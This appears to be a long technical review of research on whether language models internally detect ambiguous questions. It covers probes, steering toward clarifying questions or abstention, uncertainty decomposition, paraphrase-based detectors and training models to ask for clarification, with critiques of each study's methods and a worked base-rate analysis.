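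For sentences like the telescope example, the best test would use a set in which no single word reveals whether a sentence is ambiguous. The following four sentences have the same number of words.

| | "with the telescope" | "with the spoon" |
|---|---|---|
| "The man saw the baby…" | ambiguous | clear |
| "The man fed the baby…" | clear | ambiguous |

People can see with a telescope and feed a baby with a spoon, but not the other way round. "Saw", "fed", "telescope" and "spoon" each appear in one ambiguous and one clear sentence, so no single word separates the two classes. Adding up a score for each word can't separate them either. The two ambiguous sentences together contain the same words as the two clear ones, so their total scores must be equal, and the ambiguous sentences can't both score higher than both clear ones. A probe could succeed only if the model had already combined the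 verb with the noun. To show that the probe had learned more than a few combinations, the researchers would need to test it on verbs and nouns it had not seen.

Random labels address a different problem, which is that a probe may be powerful enough to memorise its training examples. Llama's hidden states have more than 4,000 dimensions, so a linear probe can usually fit any labelling of 800 examples perfectly, even a meaningless one. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed assigning each word an arbitrary label, training a probe to predict these labels, and comparing its accuracy with that of the probe for the property of interest. If accuracy is nearly as high on the arbitrary labels, high accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence of how the model represents language.

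This check would suit the telescope variants. Researchers could randomly assign each final noun to one of two groups and see whether a probe learned the groups. If the same nouns appeared in the training and test sentences, the probe might do very well just by memorising which group each noun belongs to. The check would not reveal a length cue, because random labels are unrelated to length. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the one-dimension probes' results, because those probes have only a weight and a cutoff to adjust.

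Finally, a probe for ambiguity should work on kinds of ambiguity that were not in its training data. A probe that passed every test on AmbigQA and SituatedQA might still detect only missing details. One could train it on those questions and test it on the telescope sentence, "Kermit croaked" and "Every kid climbed a tree", each matched with a clear sentence of the same length. Failure would mean that the model detects missing details but perhaps has no general way of detecting that a sentence has two readings. The probe would still be useful, since people's questions to chatbots often lack details.

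## Does the model use what its internal states contain?

Even a probe that ignored length and every other surface cue would only show that the hidden states contain information about ambiguity, which the model might not use. A probe could probably also detect whether a question was in capital letters, though capitalization makes no difference to most answers. A model can also use information for one purpose but not another. For example, Gemma's grammar features affected its next word but barely affected its answers to questions about the sentence.

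To find out whether a model uses information in its hidden states, researchers have to change that information and see whether the model behaves differently. They can remove it, for example by replacing part of a hidden state with its average over many inputs. If the model then asks fewer clarifying questions about ambiguous inputs, it was relying on what they removed. They can also add more of the information by steering. If the model then asks more clarifying questions, the hidden states can influence this behaviour, but the change may be larger than any that a real question produces. Steering therefore gives weaker evidence of what a model normally does than removal does.

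### Turning answers into abstentions

Zhang and colleagues steered the same three models they had probed. They wanted a vector that would make a model abstain instead of answering an ambiguous question, where abstaining means either asking for clarification or declining to answer. They started with 100 ambiguous questions on which the model had abstained and 100 clear questions it had answered. They appended text to each question to reinforce the intended style of response.

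They averaged the hidden states over each prompt's tokens and subtracted the midpoint between the two groups. Then they used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of points varies most. If the two groups are far apart, that direction runs from one to the other. Calling it Δ, they steered by changing a hidden state *h* to

h + α(m ⊙ Δ)

Here α sets the strength of the push, and *m* is a mask, a list of ones and zeros. The symbol ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so only the dimensions marked 1 change. Mistral's smallest mask had a single 1, at dimension 2070.

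The test used 500 ambiguous questions from each dataset, all of which the model had answered directly before steering. The table shows how many of those answers became abstentions. The third column covers the dimension most important for the probe in Mistral and Gemma, and the three most important in Llama.

| Model | Dataset | One to three dimensions | Top 50 | Top 100 | Full vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
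| Mistral 7B | AmbigQA | 18.0% | 27.4% | 38.4% | 68.8% |
| | SituatedQA | 23.8% | 32.8% | 35.4% | 73.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AmbigQA | 52.0% | 54.6% | 58.2% | 62.8% |
| | SituatedQA | 50.4% | 62.6% | 74.0% | 93.2% |
| Gemma 7B | AmbigQA | 13.2% | 20.0% | 28.8% | 53.6% |
| | SituatedQA | 11.6% | 16.0% | 17.6% | 56.8% |

They also reversed the vector and applied it to 500 ambiguous questions on which the model had abstained. Changing the same one to three dimensions turned 52.6% to 56.2% of Llama's abstentions into direct answers, and 16.6% to 22.6% of Mistral's and Gemma's.

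Zhang and colleagues stress how much effect a few dimensions have. The smallest mask has at least ten times the effect of any other per dimension changed. But the vector's entries differ in size. Averages in the dimensions with huge values depend on prompt length, so they can vary far more than averages in other dimensions. Principal component analysis finds the direction of largest variation, so in Mistral and Llama the vector may lie mostly along those dimensions. The smallest mask would then keep most of the push, and the vector might partly reflect prompt length.

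### Ambiguity or abstention?

One group of prompts contained ambiguous questions on which the model had abstained, and the other contained clear questions it had answered. A vector that captured only the model's tendency to abstain would therefore have produced the same results, including in the reverse test. If the two groups received different appended text, as the text's purpose implies, the vector also reflects the difference between an abstaining style and an answering style.

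The steered responses suggest that the vector at least partly represents abstention. GPT-4.1 judged whether each response was an abstention, and it was instructed to count "I do not have real-time information" as one. Zhang and colleagues give three examples of steered responses. When asked who had won the most men's world cups, Mistral said that the answer depended on the context, which suggests more than one reading. When asked for the most-viewed video on YouTube, Llama said that it could not search for a specific video. Gemma declined to name the current prime minister of Iraq because it had no access to real-time information. Neither Llama nor Gemma mentioned a missing detail or a second reading.

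A better comparison would use only questions that the model answered, some ambiguous and some clear, so that the vector could not simply separate abstaining from answering. Zhang and colleagues already had both kinds of question. The clear questions would need to be as long as the ambiguous ones, or the vector could still represent length. If this vector made a model ask "Which country?", information related to ambiguity would be affecting its behaviour.

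Researchers could also compare the ambiguous questions on which the model abstained with those it answered. If a vector from this comparison worked and the other did not, the original result would be about abstention. Either way, they should count clarifying questions separately from refusals, because a model can refuse without detecting any ambiguity.

### Would any disturbance do the same?

Changing important dimensions can alter a model's behaviour whatever they represent. Sun and colleagues set four of the huge values in Llama 2 7B to zero, and average accuracy on five tests fell from 69% to 37%. Setting four ordinary values to zero made no difference. When Oh and colleagues disabled the weights that produce the huge values in an instruction-following version of Llama 3 8B, the model could only repeat the user's prompt. These effects don't show that the values represent the answers to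 the tests or the ability to hold a conversation.

Zhang and colleagues' steered models still wrote fluent, relevant sentences. But a disturbance too mild to spoil a model's writing could still make it less sure of its facts and more likely to decline to answer.

Another of their tests makes a general disturbance a less likely explanation. They applied the original vector, which pushes towards abstaining, to questions on which the models had already abstained. Only 1.2% to 7.4% of those responses changed, far fewer than when they reversed the vector. If both pushes were equally strong, their direction must matter. This is evidence that the dimensions can push a model towards abstaining or answering, but not that they represent ambiguity.

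Zhang and colleagues do not report running the usual control, which is to steer with random vectors of the same size. When the mask covers a single dimension, the equivalent control is to change other dimensions by the same amount. If many of them produced as many abstentions, the effect would not be specific to dimension 2070.

Removing the information would test more directly whether the model uses it. Researchers could replace Mistral's huge values with their averages while the model reads ambiguous questions, as Owen and colleagues did for ordinary text. If the model asked for clarification just as often, it would not have been relying on variations in those values.

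### Signals that don't show up in responses

Two recent studies found signs of ambiguity in models' hidden states but not in their responses. The first, *Looking Beyond the One* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2026), calls a question about a picture ambiguous if different parts of the picture each support a valid answer. "What colour is the cup?" would be ambiguous for a picture with a red cup and a blue one. Vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input, usually gave one answer to ambiguous questions, although probes found ambiguity-related signals in their hidden states.

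The researchers then used those signals to decide when a model should consider several parts of the picture and give more than one answer. This produced more valid answers without too many invented ones, so the signals are informative. But the researchers' method used them, not the model's usual answering process. The signals might also reflect something simpler than ambiguity, such as the number of objects in the picture.

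The second study, Kaide and Inoue's *LLMエージェントにおける指示曖昧性の内部表現解析* (2026), is in Japanese. It tested models that turn instructions into commands for placing blocks in a three-dimensional grid. An instruction to put a green block on top, for example, might not make clear on top of what. Their "ambiguous" category also includes instructions that contradict the current arrangement of blocks, so it is broader than the one used here.

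Kaide and Inoue counted a model as having detected ambiguity if it used a word such as "unclear" or gave no valid command. They scored both models and probes with macro F1. F1 combines the share of flagged instructions that are ambiguous with the share of ambiguous instructions that are flagged, and macro F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for clear instructions. The table shows the results for a prompt that gave examples, asked the model to reason first, and told it to output "AMBIGUOUS" if an instruction was too ambiguous to carry out.

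| Model | Model's response | Best probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.511 | 0.606 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.588 | 0.625 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.624 | 0.625 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.533 | 0.584 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.598 | 0.621 |

In both families, the gap was smaller for larger models, and for Qwen3-14B it nearly disappeared. Even the larger gaps may be exaggerated, because each probe score is the best across many layers and positions. The test set also had only 72 ambiguous instructions, with 625 clear ones.

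The gap between Qwen3-14B's responses and its probes was wider without the hint about ambiguity. The responses scored between 0.486 and 0.510, and the probes between 0.608 and 0.659. But a model that never flagged anything would score 0.47, because it would have an F1 of 0.95 for the clear instructions and 0 for the ambiguous ones. The low response scores may mean only that Qwen3-14B, when told to place blocks, nearly always tried to place them.

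The probes were not very good either. Kaide and Inoue cite earlier work in which BERT, a much older model, reached 0.732 after training on this kind of task. Reasoning first raised Qwen3-14B's success at placing blocks from clear instructions from 24% to 51% without examples, and from 29% to 53% with them, but it did not consistently improve the probes that read ambiguity from the model's hidden states. Kaide and Inoue acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, that the probes may rely on shortcuts, and that steering is a necessary next step.

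### Questions with no answer

In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) used random directions as a control for steering on a different kind of problem question, one that has no valid answer. Examples include the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined, and the result of a line of Python code that produces an error. Models sometimes give an answer anyway, such as 0 for the cotangent.

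These questions have one clear reading and no answer, while an ambiguous question may have a good answer under each reading. A model that picks one reading of an ambiguous question may still help the user, but any value it gives for the cotangent is wrong. The results can therefore show how a model might register a problem and answer anyway, but not whether this happens with ambiguous questions.

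Du and Hu compared impossible questions with similar answerable ones in 11 models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. They first removed from the hidden states the 100 directions in which answerable questions varied most, which mainly reflect features such as topic and format. They then used the difference between the two groups' averages as a direction for impossibility. On average, a random impossible question scored higher along this direction than a random answerable one 93.9% of the time. The figure was 79.9% on a separate set of maths problems where length gave no clue, so the method can detect unanswerable questions without relying on length.

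Du and Hu then compared this direction with two others, using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The first is the direction associated with refusing harmful requests, which had a cosine of 0.087 with theirs (an angle of about 85°). The second comes from comparing impossible questions where the model pointed out the problem with impossible questions that it answered anyway. Because all the questions in that comparison are impossible, the second direction avoids the confusion in Zhang and colleagues' vector. Its cosine with Du and Hu's direction was 0.40 (about 66°).

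Du and Hu conclude that models register impossibility but that this signal is poorly connected to the refusal mechanism learned in training. The low cosine with refusal supports this only modestly, because there is little reason to expect a model to use the same mechanism to correct a maths question and to refuse to help with a crime. The low cosine also depends on removing those 100 directions. In the full hidden states, which the model actually uses, the cosine averaged 0.24 and reached 0.78 in one case, mostly because of those directions.

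The steering results are more informative. Adding the impossibility direction made Mistral 7B treat some answerable questions as invalid, and subtracting it made the model answer some impossible questions whose problem it had previously pointed out. In both maths and code, these changes were 33 to 44 percentage points more common than with random directions, so a general disturbance can't explain them. Results for three other models were uneven, and Qwen3-14B responded well to steering on code but not on maths.

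The effect also needed a strong push. In one of the Mistral tests, the two weakest pushes changed 2.1% of responses, and the strongest, eight times as strong as the weakest, changed 35.4%. The differences that real questions produce may be too small to have much effect. Some samples were small, too. The 44-point result, for example, comes from 27 questions.

Du and Hu also tried questions about a passage that does not contain the answer. These are closer to underspecified questions, because they lack information rather than break a rule. When the passage did contain the answer, steering made models treat the question as unanswerable only 4 to 24 points more often than steering in random directions did. Steering may therefore have less effect on a question that leaves out a country or year than the maths and code results suggest.

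*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) also reports that adding a direction for unanswerable questions made models abstain. This effect is unsurprising because the researchers selected the direction partly by testing what happened when they added it. More notably, the direction detected unanswerable questions in other datasets better than the competing methods did.

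### Three explanations of the gap

When a probe indicates ambiguity but the model answers without mentioning it, there are three likely explanations. The signal may not affect whether the model asks for clarification or answers. It may affect that choice but be outweighed by a tendency to answer. Or the probe may be detecting something other than ambiguity.

A simple formula helps separate the first two:

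tendency to ask = k × s − h

The model asks a clarifying question when *k* × *s* − *h* is above zero. Here *s* is the strength of the ambiguity signal, *k* is how much the signal affects the decision, and *h* is the strength of the habit of answering. Suppose *s* is 2 for an ambiguous question and 0 for a clear one, *k* is 1 and *h* is 3. The results are −1 and −3, so the model answers both. If telling the model that clarifying questions are welcome lowers *h* to 1, the results become 1 and −1, and the model asks only about the ambiguous question. If *k* is 0, the signal has no effect on the decision, and lowering *h* makes the model equally likely to ask about either question.

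The explanations therefore predict different results.

| Explanation | If researchers remove the signal | If the prompt welcomes clarifying questions | If clear and ambiguous questions have the same surface cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No connection | No change | The model asks more about clear and ambiguous questions alike | The probe still works |
| Outweighed by habit | The model asks even less about ambiguous questions | The model asks more, mainly about ambiguous questions | The probe still works |
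| Probe reads something else | No specific effect on ambiguous questions | No clear prediction | The probe does little better than chance |

Some evidence suggests that models answer out of habit. With the hint, Qwen3-14B's score on the block task rose from 0.510 to 0.624, about the same as its best probe's. Su and Cardie found that Claude Sonnet rarely asked for clarification, but when it did, the question it had been given was nearly always ambiguous. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) interrupted reasoning models partway through unanswerable maths problems and prompted them to give an answer or explain why there was none. At that point, the models could sometimes recognise that a problem was unanswerable, even if they went on to answer it.

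However, a prompt that mentions ambiguity could, besides weakening a habit, make the model look for ambiguity or cause a signal to affect its response when it otherwise would not. In the formula, the prompt might raise *s* or *k* as well as lower *h*. A better test would permit clarifying questions without mentioning ambiguity, and would also check how often the model asked them about clear inputs.

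Du and Hu's results suggest a weak connection between models' internal states and their behavior on impossible questions. Steering along the impossibility direction changed what models did, and that direction partly matched the difference between pointing out a problem and answering anyway. The connection could be weaker or absent for ambiguous questions.

The third explanation is a serious possibility for Zhang and colleagues' probes, because the dimensions they relied on may mainly reflect length. But surface cues don't explain every probe. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) compared probes for unanswerable questions with a classifier based only on which words a question contained. The probes did much better on maths problems and on questions about a passage. When the unanswerable questions were about things nobody knows, the words alone were enough to tell them from answerable ones.

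More than one explanation may be true, even for the same model. A probe might pick up partly on length and partly on a real signal that only weakly affects the response. None of these studies ran all three tests on the same model and the same ambiguous questions, so they can't show how much of the gap each explanation accounts for.

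## How can a model's recognition of ambiguity be drawn out or monitored?

Developers can try to get a model to reveal ambiguity even though researchers don't yet agree on why it usually answers without comment. They can compare several of the model's answers and treat disagreement as a warning, use a probe to decide when the model should ask for clarification, or train the model to ask. Each approach has had some success, but the gains on text are often small. A detector that does well on a test with equal numbers of ambiguous and unambiguous inputs can still be wrong about most of the inputs it flags in everyday use.

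### Why a model's answers disagree

Suppose a model answers "When did the team win the championship?" ten times, giving 1994 five times and 2003 five times. The answers may vary because the model switches between a basketball team and a hockey team that each won once, or because it interprets "the team" the same way each time but is uncertain about the year. In the first case, the right response is to ask which team the user means. In the second, that question would be useless, and the right response is to look up the year or state that it is uncertain.

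The usual measure of disagreement is entropy, which can't tell these cases apart. If *p* is the share of answers that give each year, the entropy in both cases is

H = −Σ p log₂ p = −(½ log₂ ½ + ½ log₂ ½) = 1 bit

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, separate the two cases by clarifying the question before the model answers it. A language model first writes several clarifications, such as "I mean the basketball team." The model under test then answers each clarified question several times. The total uncertainty across all these answers has two parts:

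H(Y) = [H(Y) − average H(Y | C)] + average H(Y | C)

Here Y is the answer and C is the clarification. The last term is the uncertainty that remains after clarification, which mostly reflects what the model doesn't know. The term in brackets is the uncertainty that clarification removes, which Hou and colleagues use to measure ambiguity.

| Case | Total | Left after clarification | Due to ambiguity |
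|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, and the model knows both years | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| One team, and the model is torn between two years | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

In the first case, the model always answers 1994 when the question specifies the basketball team and 2003 when it specifies the hockey team, so clarification removes all the uncertainty. In the second case, there is nothing to clarify, and the answers stay evenly split.

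The method can also expose an ambiguity that a model passes over. If the model always assumes the basketball team, it will answer 1994 all ten times, and sampling alone will show no uncertainty. But if the clarifications cover both teams, the answers to the clarified questions will include both years, and the full bit of uncertainty will reappear. If they cover only the basketball team, every answer will again be 1994, and the method will miss the ambiguity.

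Researchers often compare ambiguity detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen ambiguous input higher than a randomly chosen clear one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. On 200 AmbigQA questions, disagreement among GPT-3.5's answers had an AUROC of 0.549, and asking the model directly about ambiguity gave 0.550. When Hou and colleagues clarified the questions first, the AUROC rose to 0.717 if GPT-4 wrote the clarifications and to 0.898 if annotators wrote them.

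The main difficulty is therefore finding the readings. The 0.898 is a ceiling rather than a realistic target, because the people who wrote those clarifications had also decided which questions were ambiguous. Even the 0.717 depended partly on GPT-4, which was given the 16 most similar questions as examples for each set of clarifications it wrote. For comparison, GPT-4.1's direct judgements in Su and Cardie's study correspond to about 0.68 on a different sample of AmbigQA.

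The method did better, scoring 0.813, on a set of deliberately ambiguous instructions. However, ChatGPT generated those instructions and a ChatGPT model also wrote the clarifications, which may have made the intended readings easy to find. More surprisingly, the method also found ambiguity in a collection of school maths problems that researchers normally treat as clear. In one problem, it detected that "this" could refer either to watching shows alone or to watching shows and another activity.

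A system that has already written the clarifications can show them to the user as options. But the method requires extra computation. Hou and colleagues used ten samples to estimate the distribution of a model's answers, so a question with four clarifications needs about forty answers before the system can decide whether to reply.

### Finding the other reading

Models sometimes fail to find a second reading even when told that there is one. In *Ambiguity Resolution in Text-to-Structured Data Mapping*, Hu, Shu and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.3 70B for two interpretations of "Show all Spanish-speaking gate agents and pilots." The model gave two sentences with the same meaning. When the researchers inserted a meaningless placeholder before "pilots", it produced both readings, one covering all the pilots and the other only those who speak Spanish.

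They got the same result from the original sentence by increasing the activity of a single sparse-autoencoder feature. They argue that ambiguity arises when a concept is missing from the model's internal states, and that the feature supplied the missing concept. But the feature's label was "Start of new paragraph or point in explanatory text", which has nothing to do with pilots or languages. The feature may instead have pushed the model to make its second interpretation different from its first.

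Hu and colleagues also used the idea to build a detector. They had the model write two interpretations of every question, then used the autoencoder's features to measure how far apart the question and its interpretations were. The distances tended to be larger for ambiguous questions. The detector classified 86.25% of the questions correctly, compared with 77.75% and 70% for two methods that used ordinary vectors.

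The model wrote the clear questions in this test as interpretations of the ambiguous ones. The detector may therefore have separated people's questions from a model's rewrites, much as some probes may separate original questions from longer ones. The researchers also set the detector's threshold on the same data they used to calculate its accuracy. *Concept based Ambiguity Resolution in LLMs* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, published version) likewise uses predicted missing concepts to help a model choose the right software tool for a vague request. This may improve the model's choices, but the user still doesn't learn that the request was vague.

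### Small changes to the wording

A detector can look for ambiguity by rewording the question and checking whether the answers change, instead of asking for the readings. In *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, Chen and colleagues warn against having a language model do the rewording, because it has to interpret the question first. It might turn "When did the team win the championship?" into "What year did the basketball team win the title?" All the answers would then agree, and the detector would wrongly label the original question clear.

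Their alternative is a program that rewords questions using eleven fixed rules, which require no understanding of the question. Some rules replace a word with a synonym from WordNet, a dictionary database. Others expand "Who's" to "Who is", change "Who won?" to "Which person won?", or add an opening such as "Hey so". A second version of the detector uses the model's internal signals to find the three words that most affect the model's answer, and changes only those.

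The detector pools the answers to the original and reworded questions and measures how much they disagree. A separate model estimates how far each pair of answers agrees in meaning, which gives a table of scores, A, between 0 and 1. If D is a table with the row totals of A on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the detector calculates

L = I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2)

U = Σ max(0, 1 − λ)

where I is the identity matrix and the λs are the eigenvalues of L. If all the answers agree completely, one eigenvalue is 0 and the rest are 1, so U is 1. If the answers form two groups that completely disagree, two eigenvalues are 0 and U is 2. U is therefore roughly the number of different answers. It would also be 2 if fifteen answers agreed and one differed, so a single slip can count as much as an even split.

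Chen and colleagues tested the detectors on two sets of text questions. Abg-CoQA contains questions from conversations about a passage, and the AmbigQA questions came with a Wikipedia passage. The table gives each method's AUROC. The fourth column shows the best of three methods that sample answers without rewording the question.

| Model | Questions | Asked directly | Sampling alone | Fixed rules | Rewording guided by internal signals |
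|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Abg-CoQA | 0.542 | 0.543 | 0.615 | 0.629 |
| | AmbigQA | 0.525 | 0.503 | 0.630 | 0.530 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Abg-CoQA | 0.509 | 0.565 | 0.634 | 0.607 |
| | AmbigQA | 0.545 | 0.558 | 0.501 | 0.562 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Abg-CoQA | 0.518 | 0.532 | 0.650 | 0.580 |
| | AmbigQA | 0.501 | 0.558 | 0.516 | 0.563 |

Asking the models directly was little better than guessing, with scores of 0.50 to 0.55. The new detectors scored 0.50 to 0.65. They beat both alternatives on all the Abg-CoQA comparisons, but each score is uncertain by about ±0.08 because there were only 200 questions. On AmbigQA, the fixed rules helped with Qwen but did worse than plain sampling with Llama and Gemma. Chen and colleagues think the long passages led the models to settle on one reading however the question was worded.

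A better prompt also removes some of the advantage over direct questioning. Across these two datasets and two sets of questions about pictures, asking Qwen models directly gave an average AUROC of 0.488. Prompting them to work out whether the question was ambiguous before responding raised this to 0.574, while the fixed rules scored 0.641.

The evidence that paraphrasing hides ambiguity is stronger for pictures than for text. On one set of picture questions, replacing the guided rewording with a model's paraphrases reduced the AUROC from 0.708 to 0.637, and the answers disagreed less than they did with no rewording. On the text questions, the closest comparison used a language model instead of a program to apply the same fixed rules. The scores fell only slightly, from 0.615 to 0.598 on one dataset and from 0.630 to 0.617 on the other.

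Paraphrasing a question can also make a model's answers disagree for reasons unrelated to ambiguity. Huy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Semantic Entropy*, gave vision-language models reworded questions together with slightly altered pictures. The answers depended more on the wording than on the picture. When they altered only the picture, a model that had repeatedly called an object a "pouch" also called it a "bag" and a "pocket".

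The fixed rules have a similar weakness. One of Chen and colleagues' examples changes "Who won the game?" to "Who prevailed the game?", which is ungrammatical and might alter an answer for that reason alone. Synonyms can also remove the ambiguity, as replacing "croaked" with "died" in "Kermit croaked" would.

More fundamentally, the detector does not distinguish ambiguous questions from ones the model is unsure how to answer, since a model that is unsure of a fact may also change its answer when the wording changes. With Gemma on one set of picture questions, the detector caught 376 of 540 ambiguous questions and wrongly flagged 46 of 180 clear ones. Of those 46, 22 asked the model to count something, which models often find hard. Nearly all the ambiguous questions it missed were about references such as "that one". Methods based on disagreement detect less ambiguity when a model settles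 firmly on one reading, and for many of these questions the model gave at most two different answers across all the rewordings.

Chen and colleagues also showed the model the answers it had given to reworded questions and told it to commit to one answer. On AmbigQA, this raised Qwen's accuracy from 12% to 27% on ambiguous questions and from 16% to 34% on clear ones. The larger gain on clear questions suggests that the extra answers mainly helped with uncertainty about facts. The procedure also gives the user a single answer, with no sign that the question had another reading.

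### Letting a probe decide when to steer

A probe needs only one pass through the model, which takes much less computation than collecting dozens of answers. In *AMBISTEER*, Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) combine a probe with steering for questions about pictures, such as "What is the man holding?" when the picture shows several men. If the probe predicts the question is ambiguous, they steer the model towards asking for clarification or answering for each man. If it predicts the question is clear, they steer the model in the opposite direction.

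Their steering vector comes from pairs of responses to the same picture and question. One response asks for clarification or covers several readings, and the other picks a single reading. In the main version, the model sees both responses as options A and B, and the two inputs differ only in the final letter. If *h*⁺ and *h*⁻ are the hidden states for the two choices, the vector at each layer is the average difference over N pairs:

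v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

Both inputs contain the same question, so the vector, unlike Zhang and colleagues', can't reflect differences between ambiguous and clear questions, including length. It represents a way of responding, and the probe separately predicts whether that response is appropriate.

The researchers tested three models with about 8 billion parameters each. They used the ClearVQA dataset to test whether the models asked for clarification, and the AQuA dataset to test whether the models gave answers for several possible referents. On ambiguous ClearVQA questions, Qwen3-VL asked for clarification 3% of the time with steering alone, 44% with only a prompt instruction to ask about ambiguous questions, and 92% with both.

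When every input was steered, prompting and steering produced the behaviour intended for ambiguous questions on 86.4% of them, but also on 66.3% of clear questions, averaged over all three models and both datasets. When the probe chose the steering direction, these rates fell to 73.6% and 17.0%, and the share of inputs that the models handled appropriately rose from 59.0% to 77.0%.

Prompting without steering did better than the 59.0% alternative, handling an average of 61.6% of inputs appropriately, so the full system's advantage over a simple instruction was about 15 percentage points. A simpler version of the system would use the probe only to decide whether to include the instruction. Riedler and colleagues did not compare their method with this version, which might work nearly as well for models that already follow the instruction closely.

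The probes correctly classified 77.2% of the ClearVQA questions and 93.8% of the AQuA questions. The higher AQuA score is not necessarily better evidence that the model detected ambiguity. The table compares the probes with a classifier given the words of the question without the picture. The layer results come from cross-validation on the training data, and the other two columns come from the test questions.

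| Dataset | Layer 0 | Best layer | Probe on test questions | Words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClearVQA | 63.9% | 80.2% | 77.2% | 59.2% |
| AQuA | 88.8% | 95.1% | 93.8% | 83.7% |

Whether "What is the man holding?" is ambiguous depends on how many men are in the picture. Yet a classifier that used only the words of the question was right 83.7% of the time on AQuA. The wording of those questions must therefore reveal much about whether they are ambiguous, which would also explain why the probe was already so accurate at layer 0. The probe beat the word classifier by 18 points on ClearVQA, compared with 10 on AQuA. The ClearVQA probe, though less accurate, may therefore depend more on the combination of question and picture.

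How the datasets were labelled probably contributed to this difference. ClearVQA's questions were all meant to be ambiguous, but when Riedler and colleagues had someone check 1,928 of them against the pictures, only 995 were ambiguous and 633 were clear. The ambiguous and clear questions therefore came from the same procedure, and their wording offered fewer clues to which were ambiguous. In AQuA, the ambiguous and clear questions came from different levels of a dataset designed around ambiguity.

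The full system also failed for different reasons on the two datasets. On ClearVQA, the probe had misclassified the question in 72% to 96% of the mistakes, depending on the model. On AQuA, the probe was right in most of the mistakes, but the model failed to respond as intended. In a sample of 50 ambiguous questions per model, 9 to 16 responses covered several referents but described something in the picture incorrectly.

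Riedler and colleagues steered all three models with a probe on Qwen3-VL's hidden states. This limits what the results show about recognition in the other two models, which were responding to ambiguity detected in Qwen3-VL's hidden states rather than their own. Probes on their own hidden states were about as accurate, so each could probably have used its own.

### Teaching a model to ask

Steering leaves the model unchanged, so the developer has to keep the probe and the vector running alongside it. Training can make the behaviour part of the model, but the developer has to decide which questions the model should learn to ask for clarification on. Human labels are one way to decide, but *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model may lack the knowledge to recognise an ambiguity that annotators saw. For example, a model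 that knows of only one national championship has no reason to find "the national championship" ambiguous.

They therefore based the training on the ambiguity that each model seemed to perceive. They first collected the AmbigQA questions that the model handled wrongly, then had it add detail to each one. For "How many pages in a brave new world?", the model specified the 1932 edition of Aldous Huxley's book. They compared the model's average uncertainty about each token in the two versions:

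information gain = average entropy of original − average entropy of detailed version

If the gain exceeded a threshold, they treated the original question as ambiguous, regardless of its human label, and trained the model to respond with a clarifying question. They mixed in an equal number of questions the model already handled correctly, so that it would not ask for clarification on every question.

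The resulting models detected ambiguity better than models trained on the human labels, even with far fewer examples. On questions whose answers depend on location, Llama 2 7B reached an F1 score of 43.1 after training on 3,088 examples, versus 41.5 with all 10,036 human-labelled ones. When the researchers instead chose human-labelled ambiguous questions with the *lowest* information gain, the score fell to 35.0. This supports the researchers' view that training a model to ask about ambiguity it can't perceive is counterproductive.

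A fall in average entropy may not mean that the original question was ambiguous, because adding detail makes a question longer, and later words are often easier to predict with more context before them. The approach also can't correct gaps in what a model has learned. If a model has learned about only one championship, the training won't teach it to request clarification about which one the user means, although that is when answering without clarification is most likely to mislead. The tested models, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, are now several generations old.

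More recent work rewards models for asking useful clarifying questions. *CIGAsk*, the method in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different responses and learns from the rewards they earn. One reward depends on how much information a clarifying question brings in. With this reward alone, the model asked useful questions but too few of them. A second reward, for asking about ambiguous inputs, led to more questions but less useful ones. With both rewards, a 7-billion-parameter model reached an F1 of 0.795 on questions about financial tables and text.

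CIGAsk still needs human labels for the second reward. The paper suggests replacing them with an estimate based on how much the model's sampled answers vary, but that would again make it hard to tell ambiguity from ignorance, unless the method also separated the two as Hou and colleagues do. Training also used a simulated user that answered the model's questions cooperatively and accurately, while real users may reply vaguely or not at all. The idea that ambiguity depends on the model persists in *What Is a Clarification?* (2026), subtitled "Estimating Model-Dependent Input Ambiguity".

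### When most inputs are clear

The AmbiSteer probes were tested on equal numbers of ambiguous and clear questions. Clear inputs may be much more common in ordinary use, in which case even a low false alarm rate can produce more wrong flags than right ones.

Suppose that 500 of 10,000 inputs are ambiguous, and that a probe is equally accurate on ambiguous and clear inputs. A probe with 77.2% accuracy catches 386 of the ambiguous inputs but also flags 2,166 of the 9,500 clear ones, so only 15% of its 2,552 flags are correct. A probe with 93.8% accuracy catches 469 and wrongly flags 589, so 44% of its flags are correct. The table shows how these figures change if ambiguity is more common.

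| Share of inputs that are ambiguous | Flags that are right, 77.2% probe | Flags that are right, 93.8% probe |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 44% |
| 20% | 46% | 79% |
| 50% | 77% | 94% |

The real share depends on who uses the model and what counts as ambiguous, so a developer has to estimate it from the inputs the system receives.

Raising the probe's threshold makes its flags more reliable, but it then catches fewer ambiguous inputs. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread for clear and ambiguous inputs, the weaker probe would catch only about 20% of ambiguous inputs at a threshold that flags 1% of clear ones, and about half of its flags would be right. At the same false-alarm rate, the stronger probe would catch about 77%, and 80% of its flags would be right.

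How reliable the flags need to be depends on what the system does with them. Suppose again that a wrong answer wastes a minute, a clarifying question takes ten seconds, and a direct answer to an ambiguous input assumes the wrong reading half the time. If 15% of flags are right, answering flagged inputs directly wastes an average of 0.15 × 0.5 × 60 = 4.5 seconds, so the system should not ask. If 44% are right, it wastes about 13 seconds, so the system should ask. If the user needs only two seconds to read a stated assumption, the system should include one even when it relies on the weaker probe's flags.

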